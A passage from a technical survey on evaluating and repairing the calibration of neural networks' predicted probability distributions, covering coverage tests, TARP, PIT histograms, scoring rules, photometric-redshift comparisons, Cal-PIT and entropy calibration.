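| Prediction | Coverage of the 50% region | Coverage of the 90% region |
|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 50% | 90% |
| B (peaks too narrow) | 26% | 59% |
| C (left mode missing) | 25% | 45% |
| D (one broad Gaussian) | 19% | 99% |
| E (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 28% | 63% |

B's region extends 0.82 to either side of each centre, and 59% of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 lies that close to its mean. C covers 90% of the right-hand outcomes and almost none of the left-hand ones. E's region extends 2.13 to either side of 3 but only 0.38 to either side of −3, so it covers 97% of the right-hand outcomes and 30% of the left-hand ones. B and E have similar curves even though their errors are entirely different.

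D is unusual because it looks badly over-confident if checked only at the 50% level and cautious if checked only at the 90% level. Its 50% region runs from −2.1 to 2.1, mostly through the gap between the modes, while its 90% region runs from −5.2 to 5.2 and covers nearly all outcomes. Its coverage curve crosses the diagonal at a level of about 76%.

### Random reference points

Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), the main proposal of Lemos and colleagues, needs only samples and works in many dimensions. For each test case, one picks a random reference point r, draws samples from q, and computes the share f of samples that lie closer to r than the true value does. This share estimates the probability that q assigns to the ball centered at r whose surface passes through the true value. If q is correct, f is uniform, and plotting the share of cases with f below each level again gives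 a curve that should follow the diagonal.

The curve has to be read differently from the others. If r lies far to the left of all the samples, the samples closer to r than the truth are the ones below the truth, so f is the ordinary PIT value. Over-confident predictions push f towards 0 and 1, and predictions that are too wide push it towards ½. The curve of an over-confident network therefore lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels, and the curve of an under-confident one does the reverse.

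*A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) treats any part of the TARP curve below the diagonal as a sign of over-confidence. That rule is correct for highest-density regions, but it holds for TARP only at high credibility levels. The paper's curve lies close to the diagonal, so the mistake does not affect its conclusion. Plotting f as a histogram avoids the problem, because a U shape then indicates over-confidence and a hump indicates under-confidence.

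Lemos and colleagues prove that if coverage is correct for every rule that assigns reference points to inputs, then q equals p, provided the densities are continuous and q is positive wherever p is. The rules must include ones that depend on x. In their experiment, which used the prior as the "posterior", the TARP curve was perfectly diagonal when the reference points were drawn independently of the data, but deviated from the diagonal when they were placed near the first observation. In practice, a test uses one rule on finitely many cases, so a good TARP curve is weaker evidence that q equals p than the theorem might suggest.

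The method scales to problems where computing highest-density regions is infeasible. Lemos and colleagues used it to check reconstructions of galaxy images with 256 pixels from 500 simulated observations. An exact sampler passed, and one that used a common approximation failed. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) reduces such a curve to one number by averaging its absolute distance from the diagonal over all levels.

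### How strong a property is calibration?

A flat PIT histogram establishes what Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery named probabilistic calibration in 2007. They distinguished it from marginal calibration, which requires the average of all forecasts to match the overall distribution of outcomes. Valentin, like many others, now uses "marginal" for any property that averages over inputs. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) uses "quantile calibration" to mean that the predicted quantiles are accurate on average.

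Errors can cancel in that average. Suppose summer forecasts are uniform between 20°C and 30°C, while the outcomes are uniform between 20°C and 25°C. Suppose also that winter forecasts are uniform between 0°C and 10°C, while the outcomes are uniform between 5°C and 10°C. Summer days give PIT values between 0 and ½, and winter days give values between ½ and 1. With equally many of both, the histogram is flat.

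Distribution calibration rules this out. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (Song, Diethe and colleagues, 2019) requires that the outcomes follow q across all inputs that receive the prediction q. The summer forecasts fail because the outcomes on those days never exceed 25°C. The paper proves that distribution calibration implies quantile calibration, but the converse does not hold.

The stronger property is hard to check because a network can output an enormous number of different densities and rarely repeats one exactly. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a compromise between the two properties called threshold calibration, which requires calibration within groups of forecasts that meet a threshold condition, so that decisions based on a cut-off are reliable. Valentin's simpler version sorts the test cases into three to ten bins by predicted standard deviation and runs the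 usual check in each bin. This catches a network that is over-confident where it reports low uncertainty and too cautious elsewhere.

The strongest form of calibration requires q to equal p at every input. Valentin calls this conditional calibration and considers it untestable from a finite sample. Distribution calibration is weaker, since the climatological forecaster from the first section passes it despite being wrong every day.

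### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on the outcome. Log loss, also known as the log score, is not only proper but strictly proper: every forecast other than the true distribution has a higher expected penalty. So is the CRPS from the previous section, for distributions with a finite mean:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(q, y) = \int \big(F_q(t) - \mathbb{1}[t \ge y]\big)^2 dt = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

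Here X and X′ are independent draws from q. The first term rewards samples close to the outcome, and the second offsets the first term's penalty for spread. On average, the CRPS exceeds its minimum by the integral of (F_q − F_p)², the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions, which is zero only if they agree. The energy score extends the CRPS to outcomes with several dimensions by replacing the absolute values with distances. Both scores need only samples, while log loss needs a density.

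Scores such as log loss and CRPS measure calibration and sharpness together, so they reward a forecaster for using the input, which coverage does not. The ideal forecaster, who issues N(μ,1), and the climatological forecaster, who ignores the input, both have perfect coverage. But the ideal forecaster has a lower expected log loss (1.42 versus 1.77) and a lower CRPS (0.56 versus 0.80).

The two scores can disagree about which forecast is worse. For the five predictions, the expected values are:

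| Prediction | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 2.11 | 1.78 |
| B (peaks too narrow) | 2.91 | 1.80 |
| C (left mode missing) | 10.42 | 3.00 |
| D (one broad Gaussian) | 2.57 | 1.88 |
| E (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 2.62 | 2.56 |

By log loss, B is worse than D and E because its peaks are half as wide as they should be, so an outcome two true standard deviations from a centre is four of B's standard deviations away. By CRPS, B is almost as good as the exact answer, since halving the width of the peaks barely changes the cumulative curve. E's log loss is close to D's, but its CRPS is worse than B's because its cumulative curve is off by 0.4 across the whole gap, and this penalty grows with the width of the gap.

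Scores only rank the candidates. The coverage curve or PIT histogram then gives a hint about what is wrong with the winner.

### Coverage in simulation-based inference

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest coverage experiment in this field, comparing amortised and non-amortised algorithms. Amortised methods train one network that handles any observation. Neural posterior estimation does this with a normalizing flow, and neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones, which yields the ratio of posterior to prior. The non-amortised methods, which work on one observation at a time, were sequential versions of both neural methods, a sequential method that learns the likelihood, and two forms of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the parameters whose simulated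 data resemble the observation.

The seven benchmarks were an artificial problem called SLCP, a particle collision, a spreading epidemic, a queue, a predator–prey model, stellar streams and gravitational waves. Simulation budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. For each budget, Hermans and colleagues trained five amortised networks and measured the coverage of highest-density regions on at least 5,000 fresh pairs, at levels from 5% to 95%. For the non-amortised methods, they had to repeat the entire inference for each of 300 observations. This took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for an amortised one, and was infeasible for the two astronomy problems.

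Every algorithm was over-confident on at least one benchmark. The problem was worst with small simulation budgets and with non-amortised methods, which are meant to need fewer simulations. A large budget did not guarantee good coverage. Hermans and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in the sequential methods, where later rounds don't simulate parameter values that an early round wrongly ruled out, so the error is never corrected.

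I trust the general finding more than the ranking of methods. With 300 observations, a coverage estimate near 90% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which is small compared with large failures but not with mild ones. For approximate Bayesian computation, the regions also depended on a density estimated from a limited number of samples, and Hermans and colleagues acknowledge that this alone can distort coverage. The study inferred at most three parameters per problem.

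Newer methods do better, but their coverage can still be too low. *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a flow-matching model on ten standard tasks, with 1,000 test pairs each. The model's posterior coverage was close to the stated level on eight tasks, slightly too low on one, and clearly too low on a version of SLCP with added distractor variables.

Hermans and colleagues argue that posterior regions that are too small do more harm than regions that are too large. If a physicist uses a posterior to rule out values of a particle's mass, regions that are too small will exclude plausible values and may misdirect later research, whereas regions that are too large only fail to exclude implausible ones. They therefore want posteriors to be conservative, with coverage at or above the stated level, even if that makes them less accurate. They also note that a common accuracy score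 can be the same for an over-confident posterior and a conservative one.

The argument is convincing when the posterior is used to exclude parameter values, and less convincing for other uses. An overly wide forecast also harms a planner who has to act on it. The prior meets the definition of conservative, yet it contains no information from the data. Hermans and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting how much information the posterior adds to the prior. Whether a forecast is conservative also depends on the nominal level, as D shows.

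### Remedies and what they cost in sharpness

The easiest remedy is to relabel the regions. If a network's 99.9% regions cover 90% of outcomes, we can report them as 90% regions. Kuleshov and colleagues do the equivalent for quantiles by learning a correction from data. Their method works for any regression model, given enough data.

Suppose every input had the two-peaked target, for which the correct 90% region has a total length of 6.6. Relabelling would give B, C, D and E perfect 90% coverage, but the lengths of their regions would depend on what was wrong with each. B would get exactly the correct region, because its only error was the width of its peaks. E would need a length of 7.6 and D would need 8.6. C would have to stretch its single interval from −3.8 to 9.8, a length of 13.7, most of it empty.

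Averaging several networks also helps. In experiments by Hermans and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks trained on the same data consistently had higher coverage than its average member, though its coverage was sometimes still too low. Training each member on a different resample of the data was less reliable, perhaps because each was then trained on fewer distinct examples. Averaging widens the density most where the members disagree, so the most sharpness is lost there.

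Balancing changes the training instead. Delaunoy's (2024) thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, develops it first for ratio estimation, where a classifier outputs the probability d that a pair matches. Balancing adds a penalty unless the average of d over matching pairs and its average over shuffled pairs sum to 1. The perfect classifier meets this condition, as does one that always outputs ½ and so returns the prior. Many over-confident classifiers violate it. Delaunoy reports that balanced algorithms usually produce posteriors that are close to calibrated or too wide.

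In *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023) add a penalty for bad coverage to the usual training loss. For each pair of parameters and simulated data in a training batch, they estimate g, the share of predicted probability mass that lies where the predicted density is higher than at the true parameters. They then sort these values. If the network is calibrated, the i-th smallest of the N values should be about i/N, and the penalty is the average squared gap from i/N. The conservative version counts only gaps on the over-confident side. A network that always predicted the prior would also have zero penalty, so the usual loss is still needed.

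They compared the two penalties on six of the benchmarks by the average log density at the true parameters, which drops when posteriors become needlessly wide. For ratio estimation, the coverage penalty typically scored higher than balancing and close to the unpenalised, over-confident network. A stronger penalty made the posteriors more cautious but lowered the log density, so they recommend the weakest penalty that removes the over-confidence. For posterior estimation, the coverage penalty sometimes raised the log density, presumably because it curbed over-fitting.

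The default strength was too weak for SLCP with 1,024 simulations. In posterior estimation, it was also too weak for gravitational waves at every simulation budget. The version designed for exact calibration instead of caution worked on only some of the problems. Training took about twice as long on a GPU. The method needs a density, so it does not yet apply to models that only produce samples.

For simulators that take a lot of compute to run, Delaunoy uses Bayesian neural networks, with a prior over the weights designed for simulation-based inference. These networks need no extra penalty and reduce over-confidence even with few training simulations. They lose sharpness in the same way as an ensemble.

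## When does a wrong distribution pass the standard checks?

A model's predicted distribution can be badly wrong for every input and still give a nearly perfect PIT histogram. The best-known example is estimating the redshifts of galaxies. A galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light on the way to us, indicates its distance. Measuring redshift directly requires a spectrum, and spectra take too long to record for a very large survey, so astronomers estimate it from the galaxy's brightness in a few colour filters. Galaxies at quite different redshifts can have almost the same colours, in which case the target distribution of redshift given those colours has two or more modes.

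*Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (Schmidt, Malz et al., 2020) compared twelve estimators on simulated galaxies for the Rubin Observatory's sky survey. Eleven were genuine codes, including neural networks, random forests and template-fitting methods. Conditions were ideal because the machine-learning codes had a training set drawn from the same population as the test set, and the template codes had a library representative of the simulated spectra. The twelfth, trainZ, was a deliberately absurd control that gives every galaxy the same distribution, the histogram of all redshifts in the training set.

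TrainZ scored better than all eleven codes on the PIT-based measures: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and two related statistics that average the squared gap from uniformity instead of taking the largest gap. It also had exactly the correct share, 0.0002, of galaxies with a PIT value below 0.0001 or above 0.9999. It did better than all but one of the codes at recovering the redshift distribution of the whole sample.

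The score that exposed it was the conditional density estimation (CDE) loss, the average squared difference between q and p. Expanding the square gives a term with q alone, a cross term, and a term with p alone that is the same for every code. The first two can be estimated from test cases:

$$L = E\Big[\int q(y|x)^2\, dy\Big] - 2\,E\big[q(y|x)\big]$$

The second average uses the density at the true outcome. Good scores are negative because the formula omits the constant. The table lists the extreme PIT values and CDE losses for trainZ and six of the codes. The CDE losses come from *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map* (Dey, Zhao and colleagues, 2022).

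| Estimator | Share of extreme PIT values (ideal 0.0002) | CDE loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| trainZ | 0.0002 | −0.83 |
| LePhare | 0.0486 | −1.66 |
| ANNz2 | 0.0265 | −6.88 |
| SkyNet | 0.0001 | −7.89 |
| GPz | 0.0058 | −9.93 |
| CMNN | 0.0034 | −10.43 |
| FlexZBoost | 0.0202 | −10.60 |

TrainZ has the worst CDE loss of the twelve. ANNz2 and FlexZBoost have the best PIT-based scores among the genuine codes, but ANNz2 ranks only ninth by CDE loss. Schmidt and colleagues point out that ANNz2's training gives extra weight to galaxies with suitable PIT values, so it was partly optimised for the PIT-based scores. CMNN's distributions are too broad according to their PIT histogram, yet it has the second-best CDE loss.

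Schmidt and colleagues knew of no metric other than the CDE loss that could judge individual distributions without the true ones. That seems too pessimistic, since log loss and the CRPS also penalise a forecaster for ignoring the input. Log loss would have been hard to use here, though, because several codes gave zero density to the true redshift of some galaxies, and a single such case makes the average infinite. The CDE loss penalises such misses much less, and FlexZBoost has the best score even though about 2% of its PIT values are extreme. For the five predictions of the running example, the expected CDE losses are −0.141 for A, −0.075 for B, 0.000 for C, −0.071 for D and −0.051 for E, so C, which misses a mode, still has the worst score.

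### Why ignoring the input goes unnoticed

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of the trainZ result. Suppose a model uses only a summary g(x) of the input but gets the distribution given that summary exactly right:

$$q(y|x) = p(y|g(x))$$

When inputs share a value of g, their pooled outcomes follow the distribution that the model predicts for them, as with the flow models that blend neighbouring inputs. The PIT values are then uniform within each group, so the histogram for the whole test set is flat, however large the set is. For trainZ, g is constant, so there is only one group. Highest-density regions have the correct coverage for the same reason, so checking them doesn't reveal the error either.

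More plausible models can also meet the condition. A linear model depends on x only through one weighted sum, and a method that selects variables depends only on the ones it keeps. Zhao and colleagues drew two inputs x₁ and x₂ with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and an outcome from N(x₁ + x₂, 1). They then fitted one model to both inputs and another to x₁ alone. The second model can do no better than N(1.8x₁, 1.36), which is only slightly too wide, but its mean is off by 0.8x₁ − x₂. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, the error is two standard deviations of the true distribution. Both models passed the PIT check on 200 test points.

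The argument holds only if the pooled distribution is right. TrainZ passes because its training galaxies come from the same population as the test galaxies, and it would fail on a survey with a different mix of galaxies.

### Intervals across an empty gap

A wrong distribution can pass in more ways when there are two modes. Central intervals must include the region between the peaks. For the exact prediction A, the central 90% interval runs from −4.28 to 4.28, a length of 8.6, while the 90% highest-density region has a length of 6.6. At the 50% level, the lengths are 6.0 and 2.7.

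Wasted length is one problem. Another is that an interval's coverage does not depend on where the mass inside it lies. For example, we can leave A unchanged outside the range from −3 to 3 and spread the half of its mass inside that range evenly. The new prediction puts 17% of its mass between −1 and 1, where the target has 2%. Every central interval of level 50% or more still has exactly the right coverage, because all the changes happen inside it. Checking coverage at 68%, 90% and 95% would therefore miss the error, which appears only at lower levels. The central 20% interval, for instance, covers less than 4% of outcomes.

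Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, measured the wasted length on a synthetic problem with two equal Gaussian branches. Allowing the prediction set to have separate pieces reduced its mean size from 4.82 to 2.07. Both kinds of set met the coverage requirement, so coverage alone would not favor the smaller ones.

### Opposite errors in one histogram

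The usual reading of a PIT histogram assumes that the network makes the same kind of error on every input. Suppose every input has the target ½N(−3,1) + ½N(3,1), but the network predicts E on half of the inputs and E's mirror image on the rest, so that it gives the left mode a weight of 0.1 on one half and 0.9 on the other.

Each predicted peak has exactly the right width, and only the weights are wrong. On the first half of the inputs, 50% of the outcomes land in the lowest tenth of the histogram, which gives a density of 5 there and 0.56 elsewhere. On the second half, 50% land in the highest tenth. Pooled, the density is about 2.8 in each outer tenth and 0.56 in between. The textbook interpretation of this U shape is that the predictions are too narrow.

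Using the histogram to correct the predictions would then do damage. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon's quantile correction replaces the predicted cumulative probability F by F_U(F), where F_U is the cumulative distribution of the pooled PIT values. The corrected histogram is perfectly flat. But wherever the network had predicted E, the left mode now has a weight of 0.28 instead of 0.50, and another 28% of the mass lies above 4.2, where the target has less than 6%. The correction only partly repairs the weights, and it deforms a peak that had the right shape. Dey and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that a correction computed from pooled PIT values can improve only pooled calibration.

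### Several outcomes at once

The PIT has no direct extension to an outcome with several dimensions. The joint cumulative probability, which is the predicted chance that every coordinate is at or below its observed value, is not uniform even for a perfect forecast. With two independent coordinates, it is the product of two independent uniform numbers, and 33% of such products fall below 0.1.

Computing a separate PIT for each coordinate is valid but does not test the dependence between coordinates. Suppose the target has two equal peaks at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), and the network puts them at (−3, 3) and (3, −3). Each coordinate taken alone has the same distribution under the network as under the target, so both PIT histograms are flat, even though hardly any outcomes fall where the network puts its mass.

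The remaining option is to reduce each outcome to one number and check that number, as Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025) describe in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*. One picks a function of the input and the outcome, computes it for the true outcome and for samples from q, and checks that the true value's rank among the samples is uniformly distributed. If the function is the predicted density itself, this becomes the coverage check for highest-density regions. That check catches the misplaced peaks because almost every true outcome has a far lower predicted density than the samples.

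Coverage of highest-density regions depends only on the predicted density at each outcome, so it can't distinguish two peaks of equal height. Suppose the target is N(−3,1) for half of the inputs and N(3,1) for the other half, and the network predicts ½N(−3,1) + ½N(3,1) for all of them. Its 90% region consists of one interval around each centre, and whichever peak is the real one, the interval around it holds 90% of the outcomes. Coverage is therefore correct at every level and every input, although half of the predicted mass is always around the wrong centre. Zhao and colleagues note that a correct predicted distribution implies uniform density ranks at each input, but the converse doesn't hold. For a single continuous outcome, the PIT at a fixed input is uniform only if the predicted distribution is correct, so it would detect this error.

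### A benchmark in which the rankings reverse

The two-peaked benchmark of Baattrup and colleagues, with x = y² plus noise and y between −5 and 5, shows how much the choice of check matters. They scored four models on 10,000 test cases, and also scored the single prediction per case obtained by averaging the normalizing flow's samples. The spectrum score takes one random draw per case, or the single prediction if there is only one, and compares a 50-bin histogram of these values with that of the true values. A correct model should score about 49. The calibration deviance is the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal.

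| Method | Root-mean-square error | CRPS | Spectrum score | Calibration deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 2.877 | 2.487 | 434,000 | – |
| Gaussian head | 4.049 | 1.509 | 5,400 | 0.0057 |
| Mixture density network | 4.062 | 1.286 | 61 | 0.0109 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.091 | 1.285 | 53 | 0.0117 |
| Flow, samples averaged | 2.879 | 2.486 | 182,000 | – |

Ordinary regression does best on squared error. Its predictions are all close to zero, so its error is the standard deviation of y, about 2.89. A random draw from the exact posterior has an error √2 times larger, 4.08, because the draw and the truth vary independently around the same mean. Averaging the flow's samples brings the error back down to 2.88 but makes every other metric much worse. A model can therefore lower its squared error by discarding its modes.

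The single-peaked Gaussian head has the best calibration deviance, but its CRPS is 17% higher than the mixture network's and its spectrum score is nearly a hundred times higher.

The calibration column reports coverage after Baattrup and colleagues adjusted the regions with conformal prediction, a general method for turning a model's output into regions with correct average coverage. They set aside 1,000 of the test cases, computed −log q at each outcome, and picked the threshold that the desired share of those cases met. They then measured coverage on the other 9,000. The method works for any model, good or bad, so a low deviance is close to automatic. With these sample sizes, chance alone produces a deviance of about 0.010 on average, so the difference between 0.0057 and 0.011 means very little. The values barely changed over five training runs, but fixed random seeds generated the data,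 so the runs probably shared their test cases. The table gives little reason to think the Gaussian head is the best calibrated of the three, though it is good evidence that a wrong model can pass a coverage check.

Two further measurements did separate the models. The Gaussian head's 90% regions spanned more than half the range of y, while those of the mixture network and the flow were a few times smaller and consisted of two pieces. Baattrup and colleagues also plotted coverage against x and found that the Gaussian head covered too much at small x and too little at large x.

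A rough calculation explains that pattern. If we ignore the noise, the outcomes at a given x are ±√x, and the best Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation √x. Every outcome is then exactly one predicted standard deviation from the mean, so −log q differs between cases only through log √x. A threshold that 90% of cases meet therefore includes only outcomes with |y| below 4.5. Coverage is 100% for x below about 20 and zero for x above that, which averages to 90%, though noise would blur the boundary.

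The same group's test on top-quark pairs shows a similar reversal. For an angle with a two-peaked posterior, a transformer trained on squared error had a lower root-mean-square error than a normalizing flow (1.51 against 1.78) but a much higher CRPS (0.94 against 0.55). Adding a training penalty for mismatched overall distributions only reduced the transformer's spectrum score from 14,901 to 11,015, compared with 262 for the flow. That makes sense, since the penalty can reshape the pooled predictions but provides no information about which event should get which value.

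A flow-matching model had nearly the same CRPS (0.57) as the normalizing flow, but its calibration deviance was 0.089, compared with 0.024 for the normalizing flow. Baattrup and colleagues attribute this under-coverage partly to approximate density values. Their explanation is puzzling because they also used conformal adjustment here, which should give nearly correct average coverage however inaccurate the densities are, as long as the calibration and test events come from the same population.

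### Testing coverage near each input

All these failures come from pooling, so the natural reply is to check calibration separately in different parts of the input space. Sorting cases into a few bins is the simplest way, but it becomes impractical when the input is an image. The Local Coverage Test of Zhao and colleagues turns the problem into a regression:

1. Compute the PIT value of every test case.
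2. For a level α, mark each case with 1 if its PIT value is below α and with 0 otherwise.
3. Train a regression method to predict these marks from x. Its output r_α(x) estimates the chance that the PIT value at x is below α, which should equal α.
4. Repeat for a grid of levels and average the squared differences between r_α(x) and α. The result is the test statistic at x.
5. To find out how large the statistic can get by chance, replace the PIT values with uniform random numbers, retrain the regression, and repeat many times.

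Averaging the statistic over the test inputs gives a global test. Zhao and colleagues recommend running it first and testing individual inputs only if it rejects, with a correction for the number of inputs tested. A poor regression method misses real errors, so they suggest using the one with the lowest squared error on validation data.

Plotting r_α(x) against α for one input gives a local P–P plot, which can be read like an ordinary one. In the example with swapped weights, the pooled chance of a PIT value below 0.1 is 0.28, which makes the predictive distribution look too narrow. If x contains enough information to separate the two halves of the inputs, local plots would reveal two opposite errors, with a chance of 0.50 in one half and 0.06 in the other.

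The global test gave a p-value of 0.004 for the model that left out x₂ and 0.894 for the model with both inputs. Without x₂, the local p-values were high near the line x₂ = 0.8x₁, where the omission does not matter, and fell with distance from the line.

A harder example used small simulated images of galaxies, 10% of them elongated and the rest rounder. The task was to infer each galaxy's rotation angle. Zhao and colleagues trained mixture density networks with 2 to 10 components and picked the one with the lowest test loss, which had 7. The global test still rejected it (p < 0.001), and local tests showed that its posteriors were badly biased for the elongated galaxies. Comparing losses was enough to pick the best of the nine networks, but not to detect that it was wrong for a tenth of the galaxies. Kernel tests can also detect any wrong conditional distribution given enough data, but they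 don't describe the error in terms of bias or width.

### Reshaping the distribution

The regression also contains the information needed for a repair. Let r(γ; x) be the probability that the PIT value at x is at most γ. Now pick an outcome y₀ and set γ to its predicted cumulative probability F_q(y₀|x). The PIT value is at most γ exactly when the outcome is at most y₀, so r(γ; x) is the true probability of an outcome up to y₀. The corrected distribution is therefore

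$$\tilde F(y|x) = r\big(F_q(y|x);\, x\big)$$

Dey and colleagues call this method Cal-PIT. They give the network γ as an extra input and draw several random values of γ for each calibration case, so one network learns all the levels. They constrain its output never to fall as γ rises, because the output is a cumulative probability. Unlike the pooled quantile correction, the map depends on x. An exact map turns E into A by stretching the lowest tenth of the probability scale to one half and compressing the rest. At inputs with the mirror image of E, it stretches the highest tenth instead.

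In the most striking test, Cal-PIT started from trainZ and, with about 44,000 galaxies for calibration, improved the CDE loss from −0.84 to −10.71. That is slightly better than all the codes in the earlier comparison, including FlexZBoost, which was tuned for that loss. Many of the corrected distributions had two peaks. The true distributions are unknown, so Dey and colleagues looked up galaxies with similar colours and brightness, whose redshifts formed two groups where the corrected density had two peaks. TrainZ contributes no information about individual galaxies, so all of it came from the regression, and Cal-PIT was in effect a new density estimator.

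Dey and colleagues compared Cal-PIT with three conformal methods on synthetic data, where coverage at an individual input can be measured by drawing many outcomes there. In one problem, the outcome had two branches over part of the input range because the model was not shown which of two groups a case belonged to. Half of the data was used for the initial fit and half for calibration. Every method improved with more data, but only Cal-PIT consistently reached 90% coverage across the inputs, and it did so with 2,000 cases or more. In another test, the initial model was Gaussian and the target was skewed by an amount that varied with x. With 10,000 calibration cases, Cal-PIT came close to 90% coverage at all inputs, while the conformal methods still had the wrong coverage at many of them.

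Cal-PIT can't restore a missing mode. Its error bound is proportional to the largest value of p/q, and for C, which lacks the left mode, that ratio is already about 33 million at −3. The left-hand outcomes all get PIT values indistinguishable from zero, so the regression can't tell them apart. Dey and colleagues suggest widening the initial distribution. A very crude one such as trainZ is safer than a sharp one that lacks a mode. Cal-PIT also needs a single continuous outcome, although one could apply it to several in sequence, each conditional on those before it.

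### Recalibrating several outcomes together

Corrections for joint distributions are less developed. Dheur and Ben Taieb describe an earlier method that targets highest-density regions. It draws many samples from q, computes their densities, and resamples them so that these regions have the right coverage at every level. This produces samples with duplicates but no density function, and each corrected sample requires a whole batch of initial ones.

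Their own method, latent recalibration, uses the structure of normalizing flows. Running a flow backwards turns the outcome y into a noise vector z, which should follow a standard Gaussian if the flow is right. The length of z should then follow a chi distribution with as many degrees of freedom as y has dimensions. Evaluating the CDF of this distribution at each observed length gives a PIT value for each case. The method corrects the flow by stretching or shrinking the noise along each direction until the lengths match those seen in calibration data, then applying the flow as before. This stretching is invertible, so the corrected model still has an exact density.

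Dheur and Ben Taieb tested this on 29 tabular datasets with 2 to 16 outcomes each. The original flows had latent calibration errors of up to 0.3, where 0.5 is the worst possible, and the correction reduced them substantially. Log loss improved on most datasets, coverage of highest-density regions usually improved, and the energy score hardly changed. On animal photographs with 196,608 colour values each, the error dropped from 0.474 to 0.009, but log loss fell only from 5.477 to 5.465 bits per colour value.

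As the last two figures show, almost completely repairing one kind of calibration made almost no difference to the overall fit. The correction applies the same stretch at every input and in every direction, so it can fix a general excess or lack of spread but not an error that differs between modes. With one outcome and a Gaussian noise variable, the length of z is its absolute value, so the correction treats the two tails alike. Applied to E, latent recalibration would give the left mode a weight of 0.28 and put 28% of the mass above 4.2. This is the same deformed distribution that the pooled quantile correction produced, and its latent calibration would be perfect. Dheur and Ben Taieb acknowledge that latent calibration, like other kinds, may not detect every error.

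### What no method can guarantee

Local methods do much better, but a theorem in distribution-free statistics shows that, when inputs are continuous, no useful procedure can guarantee 90% coverage at every input for every true distribution.

The proof assumes a procedure that uses n calibration cases and has 90% coverage at every input for every possible distribution. Around any input x₀, we can choose a neighbourhood so small that the calibration data almost certainly contain no case from it. If we then change the distribution of y inside this neighbourhood to a uniform one over an interval of length M, the calibration data almost certainly stay the same, and so does the region the procedure returns at x₀. For 90% coverage, that region must have an average length of at least about 0.9M. Since M can be as large as we like, the average length must be infinite. One procedure with this coverage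 returns the entire number line with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise.

A network that is wrong only in a region with no test cases will pass any test. No finite amount of data can show that the predicted distribution q equals the true distribution p at every input without an assumption about how p varies between inputs.

The theorem does not rule out weaker guarantees. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over the inputs, assuming only that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Calibrating each group separately extends this guarantee to a limited number of groups chosen in advance, such as bright and faint galaxies. Each group then needs enough calibration cases, and coverage errors can still cancel within a group.

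Dey and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, Cal-PIT's intervals approach correct coverage at every input as the calibration set grows, even from a poor initial model. The initial distribution must have mass wherever the target does, and the regression must converge to the true r everywhere. The second assumption brings back the theorem's difficulty, because a regression can only converge if r changes smoothly enough for neighbouring cases to be informative, and nobody can verify this from the data alone. For a real network, this smoothness may fail where calibration matters most, for example at the edge between a region with one mode and a region with two.

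Similarly, Dey and colleagues show that the local p-values are valid for testing whether q equals p throughout a small ball around x, rather than at x alone, if the regression uses only cases from inside that ball. A small ball keeps opposite errors from cancelling out but contains few cases, so the test can detect only large errors there.

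## What does comparing the predicted entropy with a reference reveal?

We can't tell from entropy alone whether a network with low-entropy predictions is well informed or over-confident. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when their training method lowered the entropy of the first predicted token by 15% to 29% in the three language models they examined, which predict several tokens at once. Because the true distribution is unknown for such models, they note that the meaning of this drop depends on calibration, and they report the accuracy of the predictions alongside it.

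The predicted entropy is easier to interpret when compared with a reference value. The two references in use are the entropy of the target and the network's own log loss, and they detect different errors.

### Two references and the identity that links them

The entropy gap compares the two distributions directly:

$$\text{entropy gap} = H(q) - H(p)$$

The distribution q is more concentrated than p when the gap is negative and more spread out when it is positive. Computing the gap requires H(p), which is available in synthetic problems and can sometimes be estimated well, for example from a slow but trusted posterior sampler.

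The entropy calibration error replaces H(p) with the log loss:

$$\text{entropy calibration error} = H(q) - L(p, q)$$

Both terms are averages of −log q, the first over samples from the network and the second over real outcomes. The error is therefore zero if real outcomes are, on average, exactly as surprising as the network's own samples. Computing it requires only the density q and a set of test cases. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) introduced the idea, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) developed it further for generated text.

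Since the log loss equals H(p) + KL(p||q), substituting it gives

$$H(q) - H(p) = \big[H(q) - L(p,q)\big] + KL(p\|q)$$

or, in words, entropy gap = entropy calibration error + forward KL divergence.

The divergence is never negative, so the entropy calibration error is never larger than the gap. A positive error therefore means that q has more entropy than p, even when H(p) is unknown. A negative error doesn't settle which has more entropy. Suppose the target is N(0,1) and the network predicts N(5,4), which is twice as wide as the target and centred in the wrong place. The gap is +0.69, but the entropy calibration error is −2.75 because the outcomes fall far from the predicted centre. Someone who knew only the entropy calibration error might wrongly conclude that the prediction was too narrow.

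If both quantities are zero, the divergence is zero and q equals p, but either one alone can be zero even when the prediction is badly wrong.

### Entropy for the five predictions

The values below are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

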